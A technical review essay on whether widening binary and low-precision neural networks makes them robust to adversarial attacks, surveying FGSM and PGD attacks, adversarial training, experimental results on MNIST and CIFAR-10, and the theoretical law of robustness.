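# Does extra capacity make low-precision neural networks robust to adversarial attack?

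## Low-precision networks, adversarial attacks and the meaning of capacity

A neural network is a function that a computer fits to examples. It consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The result, the neuron's activation, becomes an input to the next layer. A full-precision network stores every weight and activation as a 32-bit floating-point number. In a low-precision (or quantised) network, the weights, the activations or both can take only a few discrete values. The extreme case is the binary network, whose weights, and usually activations too, can only be +1 or −1.

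People accept this restriction because it saves memory and computation. AlexNet, an image classifier with 61 million weights, takes up 249 MB at full precision. *XNOR-Net* (Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues, 2016) showed that binary weights need about 32 times less memory. Language models now use binary weights too. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion binary weights that takes up 3.9 GB, compared with roughly 54 GB at 16 bits per weight, and runs on a phone. PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* presents a successor from September 2026 that allows the weights −1, 0 and +1 and takes up 5.9 GB.

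A very small, carefully chosen change to an input can make a neural network of any precision misclassify it. Researchers can train networks to resist such changes, but low-precision networks are harder to train this way. One proposed remedy is to make them bigger, and researchers have disagreed since 2017 about whether this is necessary and whether it works.

### Adversarial inputs and how attackers find them

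An adversarial input is an ordinary input plus a small, deliberate change that makes the network give a wrong answer. The change can be invisible. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner fooled an image classifier by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel (*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, 2016).

Researchers commonly use one of three distances to define a "small" change to an image. The L0 distance counts how many pixels differ, the L2 distance is the Euclidean distance between the two images, and the L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. The perturbation size, written ε (epsilon), is a limit on the L∞ distance, so it is the most an attacker may add to or subtract from each input value. For colour photographs, a usual choice is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in near black and white, researchers go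 up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and all its weights. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. Black-box attackers usually get around this limit with a transfer attack, in which they train a substitute network, attack it, and try the resulting inputs on the real target. This often works because inputs that fool one network tend to fool others. In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) began training their substitutes with just 150 images.

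Most white-box attacks rest on a gradient. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is, and its gradient with respect to the input gives, for every pixel, the direction in which the loss grows. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, takes a single step of full size in that direction:

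x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

It is crude and fast. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST it still drove one standard full-precision network to an error rate of 89.4%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an iterative attack. The attacker starts at a random point within ε of the original image, takes a small step using the sign of the gradient, moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back within that limit, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. The attacker can then restart from another random point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their experiments used ordinary networks, though, and the losses may not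 cluster this way in a network full of hard thresholds.

The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works, rather than fixing ε and maximising the loss. In its L2 form, an optimiser minimises the squared distance from the original image plus a penalty that stays positive until the class the attacker wants has the highest score. The penalty uses the logits, the network's raw final scores, rather than the probabilities computed from them. Since the change has no fixed limit, results for this attack need to include the average distance as well as the success rate.

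Adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly after a stated attack. The attack must be stated because a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. For example, defensive distillation, which retrains a network on another network's output probabilities, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it every time.

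The standard defence is adversarial training, which generates attacked inputs during training and fits the network to them. Mądry and colleagues formulate it as a nested optimisation problem, choosing the weights that minimise the average of the highest loss an attacker can cause on each example within ε. In practice, PGD approximates this highest loss. Their trained networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST under the strongest attacks they tried, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

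When Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM inputs, they also enlarged their network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer, and the error rate on such inputs fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later concluded that withstanding strong attacks takes significantly more capacity than classifying clean inputs does. If that is right, a network with low-precision weights should run short of capacity before a full-precision network of the same size.

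### One neuron by hand

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial inputs with a calculation that needs only a single neuron. Let it have n inputs x₁, …, xₙ and weights w₁, …, wₙ, so that its weighted sum is w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. The attacker may add to each input a change dᵢ between −ε and +ε, and the sum then moves by w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ. Each term is largest when dᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ, in which case it contributes ε|wᵢ|. The largest possible move is therefore

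ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The bracket is the L1 norm of the weights. If the n weights have an average absolute value of m, the total change is εmn. This total grows in proportion to the number of inputs, which is large for images, even though no single input changes by more than ε.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can move the weighted sum of those pixels by 78.4 if the weights are +1 and −1, but only by about 2.4 if the weights are real-valued with an average size of 0.03.

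Binary weights also make the clean sum larger, and robustness depends on how that sum compares with the attacker's push. For example, suppose a neuron's decision depends on whether its sum is positive, and its four inputs are 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. With weights 0.05, −0.02, 0.01 and −0.04, the sum is 0.030 and the absolute weights add up to 0.12, so the attacker needs ε = 0.030/0.12 = 0.25 to bring the sum to zero. If each weight is replaced by its sign, the sum becomes 0.8 and the absolute weights add up to 4, so the attacker needs ε = 0.2. The push is 33 times larger for the same ε, but the clean sum is also about 27 times larger. If the first and third inputs are swapped, the binary neuron is the more robust of the two, because the attacker still needs ε = 0.2 against it but only about 0.12 against the real-valued one.

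So binary weights are not weaker merely because they are large. However, a real-valued neuron can put a weight near zero on an uninformative input, so that an attacker gains little by changing it. A neuron with weights of ±1 cannot do this, because it gives every input the same absolute weight, and these sum to n regardless of training.

### Rounding weights and activations

To quantise a number is to replace it with a nearby value from a short list. Mishra, Nurvitadhi and colleagues (2017), in *WRPN*, use about the simplest scheme there is. For a k-bit activation they clip the value a to the range from 0 to 1 and then compute

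round((2ᵏ − 1) · a) / (2ᵏ − 1)

With two bits, the possible results are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Weights range from −1 to 1 and one bit stores the sign, so the formula for weights uses 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1 instead of 2ᵏ − 1, and a two-bit weight can be −1, 0 or +1. For one-bit weights this formula would divide by zero, so the method uses the sign of the weight instead.

Rounding weights and rounding activations have different consequences under attack. The weights are fixed after training, so the attacker faces a single function with coarse coefficients. The network rounds activations again for every input, including any disturbance the attacker has added. Under the two-bit scheme, an activation that moves from 0.40 to 0.44 still rounds to 1/3, so the disturbance disappears, but one that moves from 0.49 to 0.51 jumps from 1/3 to 2/3, which turns a disturbance of 0.02 into one of 0.33.

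Few "binary" networks are binary throughout. In *Binarized Neural Networks*, Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016) feed 8-bit inputs to a first layer with binary weights. Galloway and colleagues leave the first layer at full precision, which matters because that layer receives the attacker's perturbed input directly.

### How a binary network learns

Ordinary training makes thousands of tiny changes to each weight, but a weight that can only be +1 or −1 cannot change by a tiny amount. *BinaryConnect* (2015) solves this by storing a real-valued number for each binary weight, an approach that Courbariaux and colleagues extended to activations. *Latent Weights Do Not Exist* (Helwegen, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2019) calls these numbers latent weights. The forward pass uses only their signs. Training then computes a gradient, applies the small update to the latent weight, and clips the result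 to the range from −1 to 1. Suppose a latent weight is 0.03 and every step lowers it by 0.01. The binary weight stays at +1 for three steps, then flips to −1 on the fourth, when the latent weight drops below zero.

The sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and would block the training signal. The straight-through estimator replaces that derivative with 1 on the backward pass, as if the rounding had not happened. Courbariaux and colleagues keep the resulting gradient only where the value before rounding lies between −1 and 1, and set it to zero elsewhere because leaving it in place made performance significantly worse. *GDNSQ* (Salishev and Akhremchik, 2025) still uses a version of the estimator for networks with one-bit weights and activations.

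Helwegen and colleagues tested whether a binary network is a rough copy of a more precise network made up of its latent weights. When they put the latent weights back into a trained binary network, accuracy stayed about the same or fell. In their account, the size of a latent weight only records how much contrary evidence it would take to flip the sign, so it acts as a kind of inertia. The latent weights are therefore not a finer-grained version of the binary network, and they can be discarded after training.

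An attacker who relies on gradients faces the same flat function. The exact gradients of a network with binary activations are zero, so the attacker has to use the straight-through estimator or some other substitute. The quality of that substitute directly affects how robust the network appears.

### The scaling factor

Weights of ±1 produce large sums, and large sums can upset both training and the final scores. The common fix is a multiplier. Rastegari and colleagues derive theirs by asking which binary vector B and positive number α make αB the closest match to a real-valued weight vector W. Expanding the squared error ‖W − αB‖² gives

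α²n − 2α(W·B) + W·W

since B·B is always n. The last term is fixed, so the best B is the one that makes W·B as large as possible, which is the vector of signs of W. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero then gives α = (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)/n, the average absolute weight.

In the four-input example, α is 0.12/4 = 0.03. The scaled binary weights are ±0.03 and their absolute values add up to 0.12, so the attacker can move the sum as far as in the real-valued neuron. This holds in general because α is defined so that αn equals the L1 norm of W. The clean sum is also scaled by α, from 0.8 to 0.024, so the neuron still fails at ε = 0.2. Scaling one neuron therefore does not make it harder to fool, but it does keep activations and gradients at a workable size, which helps both training and the attacker.

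A scaled binary network is a binary network with a multiplier, either computed or learned. Galloway and colleagues use a small learned number in each hidden layer, which cut the error on clean MNIST digits from about 2% to about 1%, matching full precision. PrismML attaches a 16-bit factor to each group of weights and reports 1.125 bits per weight, which is correct if 128 weights share each factor (1 + 16/128).

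### Three ways to count capacity

The capacity of a network is the richness of the set of functions it can represent. Nobody measures this directly for networks of practical size, so researchers use stand-ins, which can give very different answers. One is width, the number of neurons in a layer, or of channels in an image network. Another is the total number of weights. A third is the bit budget, the number of weights times the number of bits each one takes.

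The number of weights in a network grows roughly with the square of its width. If one hidden layer has a neurons and the next has b, connecting them fully takes a × b weights. Making every layer k times wider raises that count to ka × kb = k²ab. The first and last layers grow only by a factor of k, because the numbers of input channels and output classes are fixed. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) gives weight counts for a 40-layer image classifier at four widths, and these follow the rule closely. The memory figures below are calculated from those counts, assuming every weight has the same precision.

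| Width factor k | Weights | Memory at 32 bits | Memory at 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 million | 2.4 MB | 0.08 MB |
| 2 | 2.2 million | 8.8 MB | 0.28 MB |
| 4 | 8.9 million | 35.6 MB | 1.1 MB |
| 8 | 35.7 million | 142.8 MB | 4.5 MB |

A binary network four times as wide as a full-precision one takes less than half its memory, while one eight times as wide takes nearly twice as much. "Equal capacity" can therefore mean equal width, in which case the binary network has a thirty-second of the bits, or an equal number of bits, in which case it is about 5.7 times as wide (the square root of 32). Galloway and colleagues use "capacity" to mean width, measured as the number of kernels (small filters, one per channel) in the first layer, with twice as many in each later layer. Quadrupling the number of kernels from 64 to 256 multiplies the weights between hidden layers by sixteen.

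One reason to expect width to make up for coarse weights is that duplicate neurons allow more effective weight values. If a layer contains two identical copies of a neuron, a binary neuron in the next layer can give them the weights +1 and +1, −1 and −1, or one of each, so its effective weight on the duplicated signal is 2, −2 or 0. The zero lets it ignore the signal, which a single binary weight cannot do. With k copies, there are k + 1 effective values. A wider binary network can represent this arrangement, though training may not find it.

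Extra width does make binary networks more accurate on clean images, though the networks that show this were not tested under adversarial attack. Mishra and colleagues trained binary versions of ResNet-34, another image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection and got 60.5% accuracy at normal width, 69.9% at double width and 72.4% at triple width, against 73.6% for the full-precision network at normal width. This comparison favours the binary networks, because the full-precision network was not widened. For AlexNet they widened both. Doubling the filters raised the binary network's accuracy from 44.2% to 48.3% and the full-precision network's from 57.2% to 60.5%, so the gap narrowed only from 13.0 points to 12.2.

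### The question in dispute

Does extra capacity make a low-precision network robust to adversarial attack, and does it help such a network more than a full-precision one of the same width or bit budget?

Galloway and colleagues argue that a scaled binary network, if wide enough, can use its extra capacity to resist attack and match a full-precision network. Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, attribute the apparent robustness of binary networks to gradient masking, meaning that adversarial inputs existed but the attacker's gradients were useless for finding them. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, attribute the weakness of low-precision networks to rounding error in the activations rather than a lack of capacity. In their account, the attacker's small disturbance grows as it passes from layer to layer, and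 once it is large enough, rounding enlarges it further.

The question is still open. *Breaking TinyML* (2026), a security analysis of quantised networks on very small devices, describes current understanding as limited because researchers have mostly reused conventional attacks on these networks.

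## The experiments behind the claim that capacity compensates

If binary networks run short of capacity first under adversarial training, widening should help them more than it helps full-precision networks. The experiments behind this reasoning date from 2017 to 2019 and vary width only on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Larger networks at full precision

Mądry and colleagues give a geometric reason why resisting attacks takes extra capacity. Suppose a straight line separates two classes of points on a plane. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to ε can move a point within a small square around it. Some of these squares cross the line, so a robust network needs a more complex boundary that bends to keep every square wholly on the correct side.

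*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* tested the effect of capacity on MNIST, starting with a network that had 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and 64 neurons in a fully connected layer. All three numbers were then doubled repeatedly, up to sixteen times the original width, and the networks were attacked with ε = 0.3. Ordinary training could produce an accurate classifier even when the network was small. PGD training of a small network failed, and the network gave the same answer for every image. No attacker can change a constant answer, but it is right for only about one in ten images. At sixteen times the starting width, the network has 32 filters, 64 filters and 1,024 neurons, the same dimensions as the one that kept more than 89% accuracy under the paper's strongest attacks. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) concludes more generally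 that adversarial training needs a high-capacity model.

The CIFAR-10 experiments compared only two networks, a simple one and a version with layers ten times as wide. The attacks used ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Simple | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM inputs | Simple | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
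| On FGSM inputs | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD inputs | Simple | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| On PGD inputs | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

With PGD training, the extra width raised accuracy by 7.9 points on clean images but by only 2.1 points under PGD attack. The simple network was therefore already almost as robust as the wide one, but it had lost clean accuracy in the process, and the extra width recovered much of that loss. The average loss on attacked training images fell about fifty-fold, from 1.11 in the simple network to 0.0218 in the wide one. The wide network therefore fit the attacked training images very well, but little of that improvement carried over to new images. On CIFAR-10, at least, something other than capacity was limiting the wide network's robustness.

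The FGSM rows are relevant to the binary experiments because most of those experiments use FGSM as their attack. A network trained on FGSM inputs can score 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD, because it has learned to recognise the narrow set of inputs that FGSM produces. Widening this network raised its FGSM score by four points but did not improve its robustness to PGD.

*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) disputes even the full-precision result. In its experiments, wider networks resisted gradient-based attacks better but not the Carlini-Wagner attack, and it concludes that capacity brings no real robustness. It attributes the difference to larger networks having smaller gradients, which hampers any attack that follows them. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss against their wide CIFAR-10 network, which kept 46.8% accuracy, about the same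 as under ordinary PGD. But they give no matching figure for the simple network, so this doesn't show what width contributed.

The researchers also examined the first layer of their robust MNIST network. The network used only three of the layer's 32 filters, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter rescales the image and sets every pixel below some threshold to zero, so an attacker gains nothing by slightly brightening a dark pixel. A binary filter, whose weights are all +1 or −1, cannot do this because it has no zero weights. The result also suggests that a network may need more capacity to find a robust solution than to store it. When the researchers built these features in by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled the resulting networks on every test image.

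### Binary networks at three widths

Galloway and colleagues extended the question to binary networks. They trained full-precision, binary and scaled binary networks on MNIST, with 64, 128 or 256 kernels in the first layer, and averaged each result over four runs. They kept the first layer at full precision in every network, so even the binary networks could in principle learn the thresholding filters that Mądry and colleagues found.

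Without adversarial training, the plain binary networks appear more robust than the full-precision ones. Under FGSM with ε = 0.1, their accuracy rises with width from 75% to 85% to 89%, while the full-precision networks stay at about 74%. At ε = 0.3 and the greatest width, the binary network scores 78% and the full-precision one 17%.

Galloway and colleagues treat this result as an outlier and suspect gradient masking, and their next experiment supports that suspicion. When they added adversarial training on FGSM inputs, the widest binary network's accuracy fell from 89% to 79% at ε = 0.1 and from 78% to 58% at ε = 0.3. A defence is unlikely to weaken a network that was already robust, so the original scores were probably too high because the attack was failing.

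The scaled binary networks are better evidence, since their multiplier keeps the scores in a range where gradients remain usable. Without adversarial training, they were less robust than full precision at ε = 0.1, but their accuracy rose with width, from 56% to 64% to 73%. At ε = 0.3 extra width did not help, and accuracy stayed between 11% and 16%. After training on FGSM inputs, they matched full precision at ε = 0.1, with 84% against 83% at the greatest width. At ε = 0.3 they were still far less accurate, with 38%, 40% and 41% at the three widths, against 63%, 72% and 70% for full precision.

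Galloway and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on 40-step PGD inputs with ε = 0.3. They kept FGSM as the test attack.

| First-layer kernels | Network | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Full precision | 94.7% | 90.9% | 80.2% |
| 64 | Scaled binary | 92.9% | 83.6% | 67% |
| 128 | Full precision | 95.8% | 92.3% | 82.9% |
| 128 | Scaled binary | 95.0% | 88.2% | 74.3% |
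| 256 | Full precision | 95.9% | 92.9% | 85% |
| 256 | Scaled binary | 96.8% | 93.4% | 85.6% |

This is the best single result for the view that capacity compensates. With 64 kernels at ε = 0.3, the scaled binary network is 13.2 points less accurate than the full-precision network. The gap narrows to 8.6 points with 128 kernels, and with 256 the binary network is 0.6 points ahead. Over that range, the binary network gains 18.6 points and the full-precision network only 4.8. Part of the difference is because the binary network had more errors to remove, but it also removed a larger share of them (56%, against 24%). Its gains were still growing, from 7.3 points for the first doubling to 11.3 for the second. Galloway and colleagues conclude that binary networks can "allocate excess capacity in response to state-of-the-art adversaries".

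The result holds when capacity is measured in bits instead of width. The widest scaled binary network has sixteen times as many weights between its hidden layers as the narrowest full-precision one, but each weight takes 1/32 of the space. It therefore uses half as many bits in those layers, yet is 5.4 points more accurate at ε = 0.3. At the greatest width, scaled binary networks are also almost as accurate as full-precision ones on clean digits. In a similar set of runs with 20-step PGD training, the clean error at that width was 1.08% for scaled binary and 1.03% for full precision.

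The claim that the binary network overtakes full precision is weaker. The two scores at ε = 0.3, 85.6 ± 0.6% and 85 ± 1%, are tied within their margins of error. The choice of attack could also change the scores by far more than 0.6 points. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained MNIST network scored 95.6% under FGSM but 89.3% under their strongest PGD attack, so FGSM overstated its robustness by about six points. For a binary network, whose gradients are only approximate, the overstatement could be larger or smaller. Galloway and colleagues did not run PGD as a test attack at each width. They did try the Carlini-Wagner attack and transferred inputs, and against the transferred inputs the widest PGD-trained networks of both kinds scored within 0.3 points of each other. *ARBiBench* (2023), a benchmark for binary networks, later described their approach as showing "fake robustness", but that criticism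 concerns their use of randomly drawn weights, not the comparison of widths.

### Weights that stop flipping

Galloway and colleagues argue that a narrow binary network benefits less from adversarial training because its weights lose their malleability, meaning that they no longer change sign as readily.

Early in training, many of the latent weights, whose signs set the binary weights, are close to zero, so a few updates can flip them. As training continues, the latent weights move towards +1 or −1 and flips become rare. At 0.01 per update, a latent weight of 0.80 needs more than eighty updates in the opposite direction to change sign. Until it does, those updates have no effect on the network's output, whereas every update to a full-precision weight changes the value the network uses.

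Galloway and colleagues introduced attacked inputs only for the last 5 of 15 epochs (passes through the training data), by which time the binary networks had largely settled. They explain that the network may never learn to classify clean digits if the attacks start too early, but that its weights are hard to change if they start too late.

The idea fits well with the finding by Helwegen and colleagues that latent weights act as a kind of inertia. But Galloway and colleagues give no count of sign flips and no results for different starting times, and their own PGD experiment counts against part of the explanation. There too, the attacks began only in the last five epochs. Yet at ε = 0.3 the widest scaled binary network reached 85.6%, compared with 41% after FGSM training. Its weights were evidently still able to change a great deal. The poor results after FGSM training must owe much to FGSM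 itself, which produces too limited a set of training inputs, as Mądry and colleagues also found. (The training procedures differed in another way as well, since the FGSM version drew a different ε for each image while the PGD version always used 0.3.)

Malleability remains a plausible reason why the narrow network did worse. With 64 kernels, the scaled binary network reached only 67% after PGD training, compared with 80.2% for the full-precision network. Galloway and colleagues do not explain how width would help, but it could do so in at least two ways. If the same share of latent weights stays near zero at every width, a network with sixteen times as many weights has sixteen times as many that can still flip. Each flip is also a finer adjustment in a wider network. Flipping one weight of a neuron with 100 inputs of ±1 changes its sum by 2, on a range from −100 to 100. With 400 inputs,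 the change is still 2, but the range is four times as wide. Counting the flips during adversarial training at each width would test the first explanation fairly directly.

### A binary network with 118 million weights

Panda, Chakraborty and Roy (2019) write in *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks* that more capacity "compensates for the 'non-malleability' of the constrained parameters to certain extent".

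For MNIST they used two fully connected networks, each with four hidden layers. The narrow network has 600 neurons per hidden layer and the wide one has 6,144. Each takes 784 pixels as input and has 10 outputs, so the numbers of weights, leaving out small extras such as biases, are

784 × 600 + 3 × 600² + 600 × 10 = 1,556,400

784 × 6,144 + 3 × 6,144² + 6,144 × 10 = 118,124,544

Making the network about ten times as wide gives it 76 times as many weights. The wide network has nearly twice as many weights as AlexNet, though it only has to recognise digits.

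Panda and colleagues first used FGSM to attack networks trained without adversarial training. Among the narrow networks, the full-precision one was more robust than the binary one from ε = 0.2 upwards. This surprised them because they had expected coarse weights to help. Among the wide networks, the binary one was more robust at every ε, scoring 89.4%, 56.1% and 33.6% at ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, compared with 75.9%, 38.5% and 26.4% for full precision.

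They then added adversarial training with a variant of FGSM that takes a small random step before the gradient step. For CIFAR-10, they used AlexNet at only one width.

| Data | Network | Clean | Smallest ε | Middle ε | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Wide binary | 96.9% | 89.1% | 74.5% | 65.8% |
| MNIST | Wide full precision | 98% | 84.8% | 71% | 61.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Binary | 79.7% | 53.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
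| CIFAR-10 | Full precision | 82.7% | 72.2% | 63.6% | 55.5% |

The values of ε are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for MNIST, and 8, 16 and 32 out of 255 for CIFAR-10. The binary network does about 4 points better on MNIST and about 20 points worse on CIFAR-10. Panda and colleagues attribute the difference to the MNIST network having excess capacity and the CIFAR-10 network having too little.

That may be right, but these results can't establish it, because the two experiments differ in their images and type of network as well as in capacity. The obvious test would have been a wider binary AlexNet, but Panda and colleagues changed width only on MNIST. Even there, they give no adversarial training results for the narrow binary network, so the table does not show how much the extra 117 million weights helped.

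Other results in the same paper make the wide binary network's advantage on MNIST look smaller. In a separate experiment on rounding input pixels, Panda and colleagues report that an adversarially trained full-precision network given ordinary 8-bit MNIST images scored 84.8%, 74.5% and 65.9% at ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. This appears to be the narrow network. If so, the wide binary network has 76 times as many weights and needs more than twice the memory, even at one bit per weight, but beats the narrow network only at ε = 0.1 and equals it at 0.2 and 0.3. The wide binary network would then beat the wide full-precision one partly because widening made the full-precision network worse.

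The CIFAR-10 results contain a similar puzzle. The rounding experiment includes an adversarially trained full-precision AlexNet, again with 8-bit images, that scored 62.2%, 53.6% and 45.5%. Each figure is exactly ten points below its counterpart in the table above, and Panda and colleagues do not explain why. The difference could come from a different training run or a mistake in one of the tables. If the lower figures are used, the binary network still scores lower than the full-precision one, but by about 10 points instead of 20.

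The attack is the bigger problem. Panda and colleagues trained on single-step adversarial inputs and tested with a single-step attack, which can be badly misleading. Mądry and colleagues' network had 95.1% accuracy under FGSM, a single-step attack, but 0.0% under PGD, a multi-step attack. The random step adds some variety to the training inputs, but nobody can tell whether that was enough without a PGD test. In the abstract of the journal version, Panda and colleagues say that discretisation alone remains vulnerable to stronger multi-step attacks and recommend combining it with adversarial training.

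### Why width might help

Panda and colleagues offer three explanations for the benefit of width. One is malleability, an idea they take from Galloway and colleagues. If width restores malleability, a wide binary network should gain from adversarial training and a narrow one should not. Their results partly fit this prediction. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, adversarial training raised the wide binary network's accuracy from 33.6% to 65.8%, a gain of 32 points, close to the full-precision network's gain of 35. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, the binary AlexNet's accuracy fell from 55.1% to 53.1% with adversarial training.

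Full-precision AlexNet improved from 61.1% to 72.2% in the same test, which suggests that the binary weights were the problem. But if the lower figure of 62.2% is correct, full precision hardly improved either, and the problem may be the training procedure or the data. The malleability explanation therefore depends heavily on which figure is correct, and the ten-point discrepancy between them is unexplained.

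Panda and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the range of the activations. They added up the absolute activations in the first hidden layer for clean and attacked digits. In the binary network, small attacks left this total roughly within its normal range, while large attacks pushed it well outside. In the full-precision network, which has smaller weights, the ranges for clean and attacked digits overlapped. They reasoned that a wider binary network would have a larger range, which might also cover the larger attacks. They admit that the analysis is "not very substantial from a mathematical standpoint" and say it mainly prompted them to try a wider network.

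It is hard to see how this would work. Each neuron in the first hidden layer has the same 784 inputs however many neighbours it has, so an attacker can move its sum equally far at either width. Adding neurons should therefore increase the clean total and the attacker's total effect by about the same factor. The next layer also receives only the signs of these sums, so an attack affects it only by changing a sum enough to flip its sign. This is the only one of the three explanations for which Panda and colleagues measured the supposed cause. They found a difference between clean and attacked inputs, but the measurement does not show that this difference makes the network fail.

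Panda and colleagues' remaining explanation is that binary weights limit how well a network can explore the data during training. Large regions around the training images then stay unexplored, and the network's outputs there are arbitrary, which an attacker can exploit. A wider network would explore more and leave fewer such regions. As support, they cite a binary AlexNet that scored 80% at ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, without any extra width, once they had rounded the input pixels to four levels. They argue that simpler images leave less to explore. But coarse rounding can also erase small changes to a pixel before they reach the first layer, which would help a network of any width, however well it had explored the data. Panda and colleagues propose no way to measure exploration, so their experiments do not test this explanation.

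## The theoretical case: fitting data robustly takes many bits

The malleability explanation is about how binary networks train. Since 2020, theorists have studied the more basic question of whether a network of a given size can represent a robust solution at all. They prove their results by counting the functions a network can represent. A network with p weights of b bits each can represent at most 2ᵖᵇ functions, so the argument carries over quite directly to low-precision networks, although most of the theorists had full-precision networks in mind.

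### The price of smoothness

The theorems measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the steepest slope of a function. It is the difference between two outputs divided by the Euclidean distance between their inputs, for whichever pair of inputs makes this ratio largest. (This L is unrelated to the L in L2 and L∞ distance.) Suppose a network should output +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the sign of the output determines the predicted class. An attacker must then move the input by at least 1/L to bring an output of +1 to zero. This minimum distance is 0.5 if L is 2 and 0.05 if L is 20.

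*A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, 2020) conjectures a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, L, of a two-layer network that fits random data. If n points are spread at random over a sphere in d dimensions, each with a random label of +1 or −1, a network with k neurons that fits all the labels should have an L of at least about √(n/k). Fitting the labels takes only about n/d neurons, but keeping L below a fixed constant would take about n, or one per data point. With 10,000 points of 100 values each, 100 neurons would be enough to fit the labels, but L would be about 10 or more. Reducing L to a small constant would take about 10,000 neurons.

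Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version that covers almost any kind of model, including deep networks. Let a model have p parameters, and let it fit n training examples of d values each "below the noise level". The noise level is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because some labels are random or wrong, so a model with a lower training error must have memorised some of the noise. Such a model has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

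√(nd/p)

When p = n, the bound is √d, which is 28 for a 784-pixel MNIST digit. It falls to a constant only when p reaches nd. The theorem assumes noisy labels because noiseless ones might follow a simple rule that a tiny, very smooth model could reproduce.

The product nd is the number of input values in the training set, and a simple construction shows why it appears in the formula. One can fit every label by placing a smooth bump around each training input, as high as its label, and adding the bumps together. The resulting function is smooth because random points in many dimensions lie far apart. Describing it takes n(d + 1) numbers, which are the training inputs and their labels. If there is room for only a quarter of those numbers, one can store projections of the inputs onto a quarter of the dimensions. This roughly halves the distances between points, so the bumps must be twice as steep,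 as the formula implies. Up to constants and logarithms, no model can fit noisy labels smoothly with fewer parameters than this construction uses.

### From functions to bits

The proof needs an assumption about the inputs called isoperimetry. It means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on nearly all inputs. In Bubeck and Sellke's definition, the probability that such a function differs from its average by t or more is at most

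2 · exp(−dt²/(2cL²))

where c is a constant that depends on the distribution. Take d = 784, c = 1 and t = 1. A function with L = 1 then differs from its average by 1 or more with a probability of at most 2 · exp(−392), which is practically zero. With L = 10 the limit is about 4%, and with L = 28 it exceeds 100%, so it no longer restricts the function. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere or cube satisfy isoperimetry, and so do Gaussian data. Nobody knows how well photographs do.

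The argument is simplest for a finite list of functions and labels chosen by coin flips. Let f be one of these functions, with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before any data is drawn. If its average value is zero or less, +1 is at least 1 away from that average, so by isoperimetry f reaches +1 on at most a fraction of roughly exp(−d/L²) of inputs, ignoring constants. (If the average is above zero, the same holds for −1.) About half of the n training examples have the label that f rarely reaches, and f must reach it on all of them to fit the data. The examples are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and the chance that f fits all the data is at most roughly exp(−nd/L²), again ignoring constants.

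Training doesn't use a function picked in advance, of course. It searches for one that fits. But if the network can represent only N functions, the chance that at least one of them fits is no more than the sum of their separate chances, a step known as the union bound:

N · exp(−nd/L²) = exp(ln N − nd/L²)

This is close to zero unless L is at least about √(nd/ln N). The bound covers all N functions at once, so it holds whichever one training produces. For example, quantising a large trained network still produces one of the functions that the quantised network can represent.

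A model with real-valued parameters can represent infinitely many functions. Bubeck and Sellke therefore lay a fine grid over the possible parameter values and show that every model is close to one on the grid. The logarithm of the number of grid points is p times a logarithmic factor, which gives the bound √(nd/p). They also cover models that fit the data only approximately, by showing that any model whose error is below the noise level must correlate with the random part of the labels.

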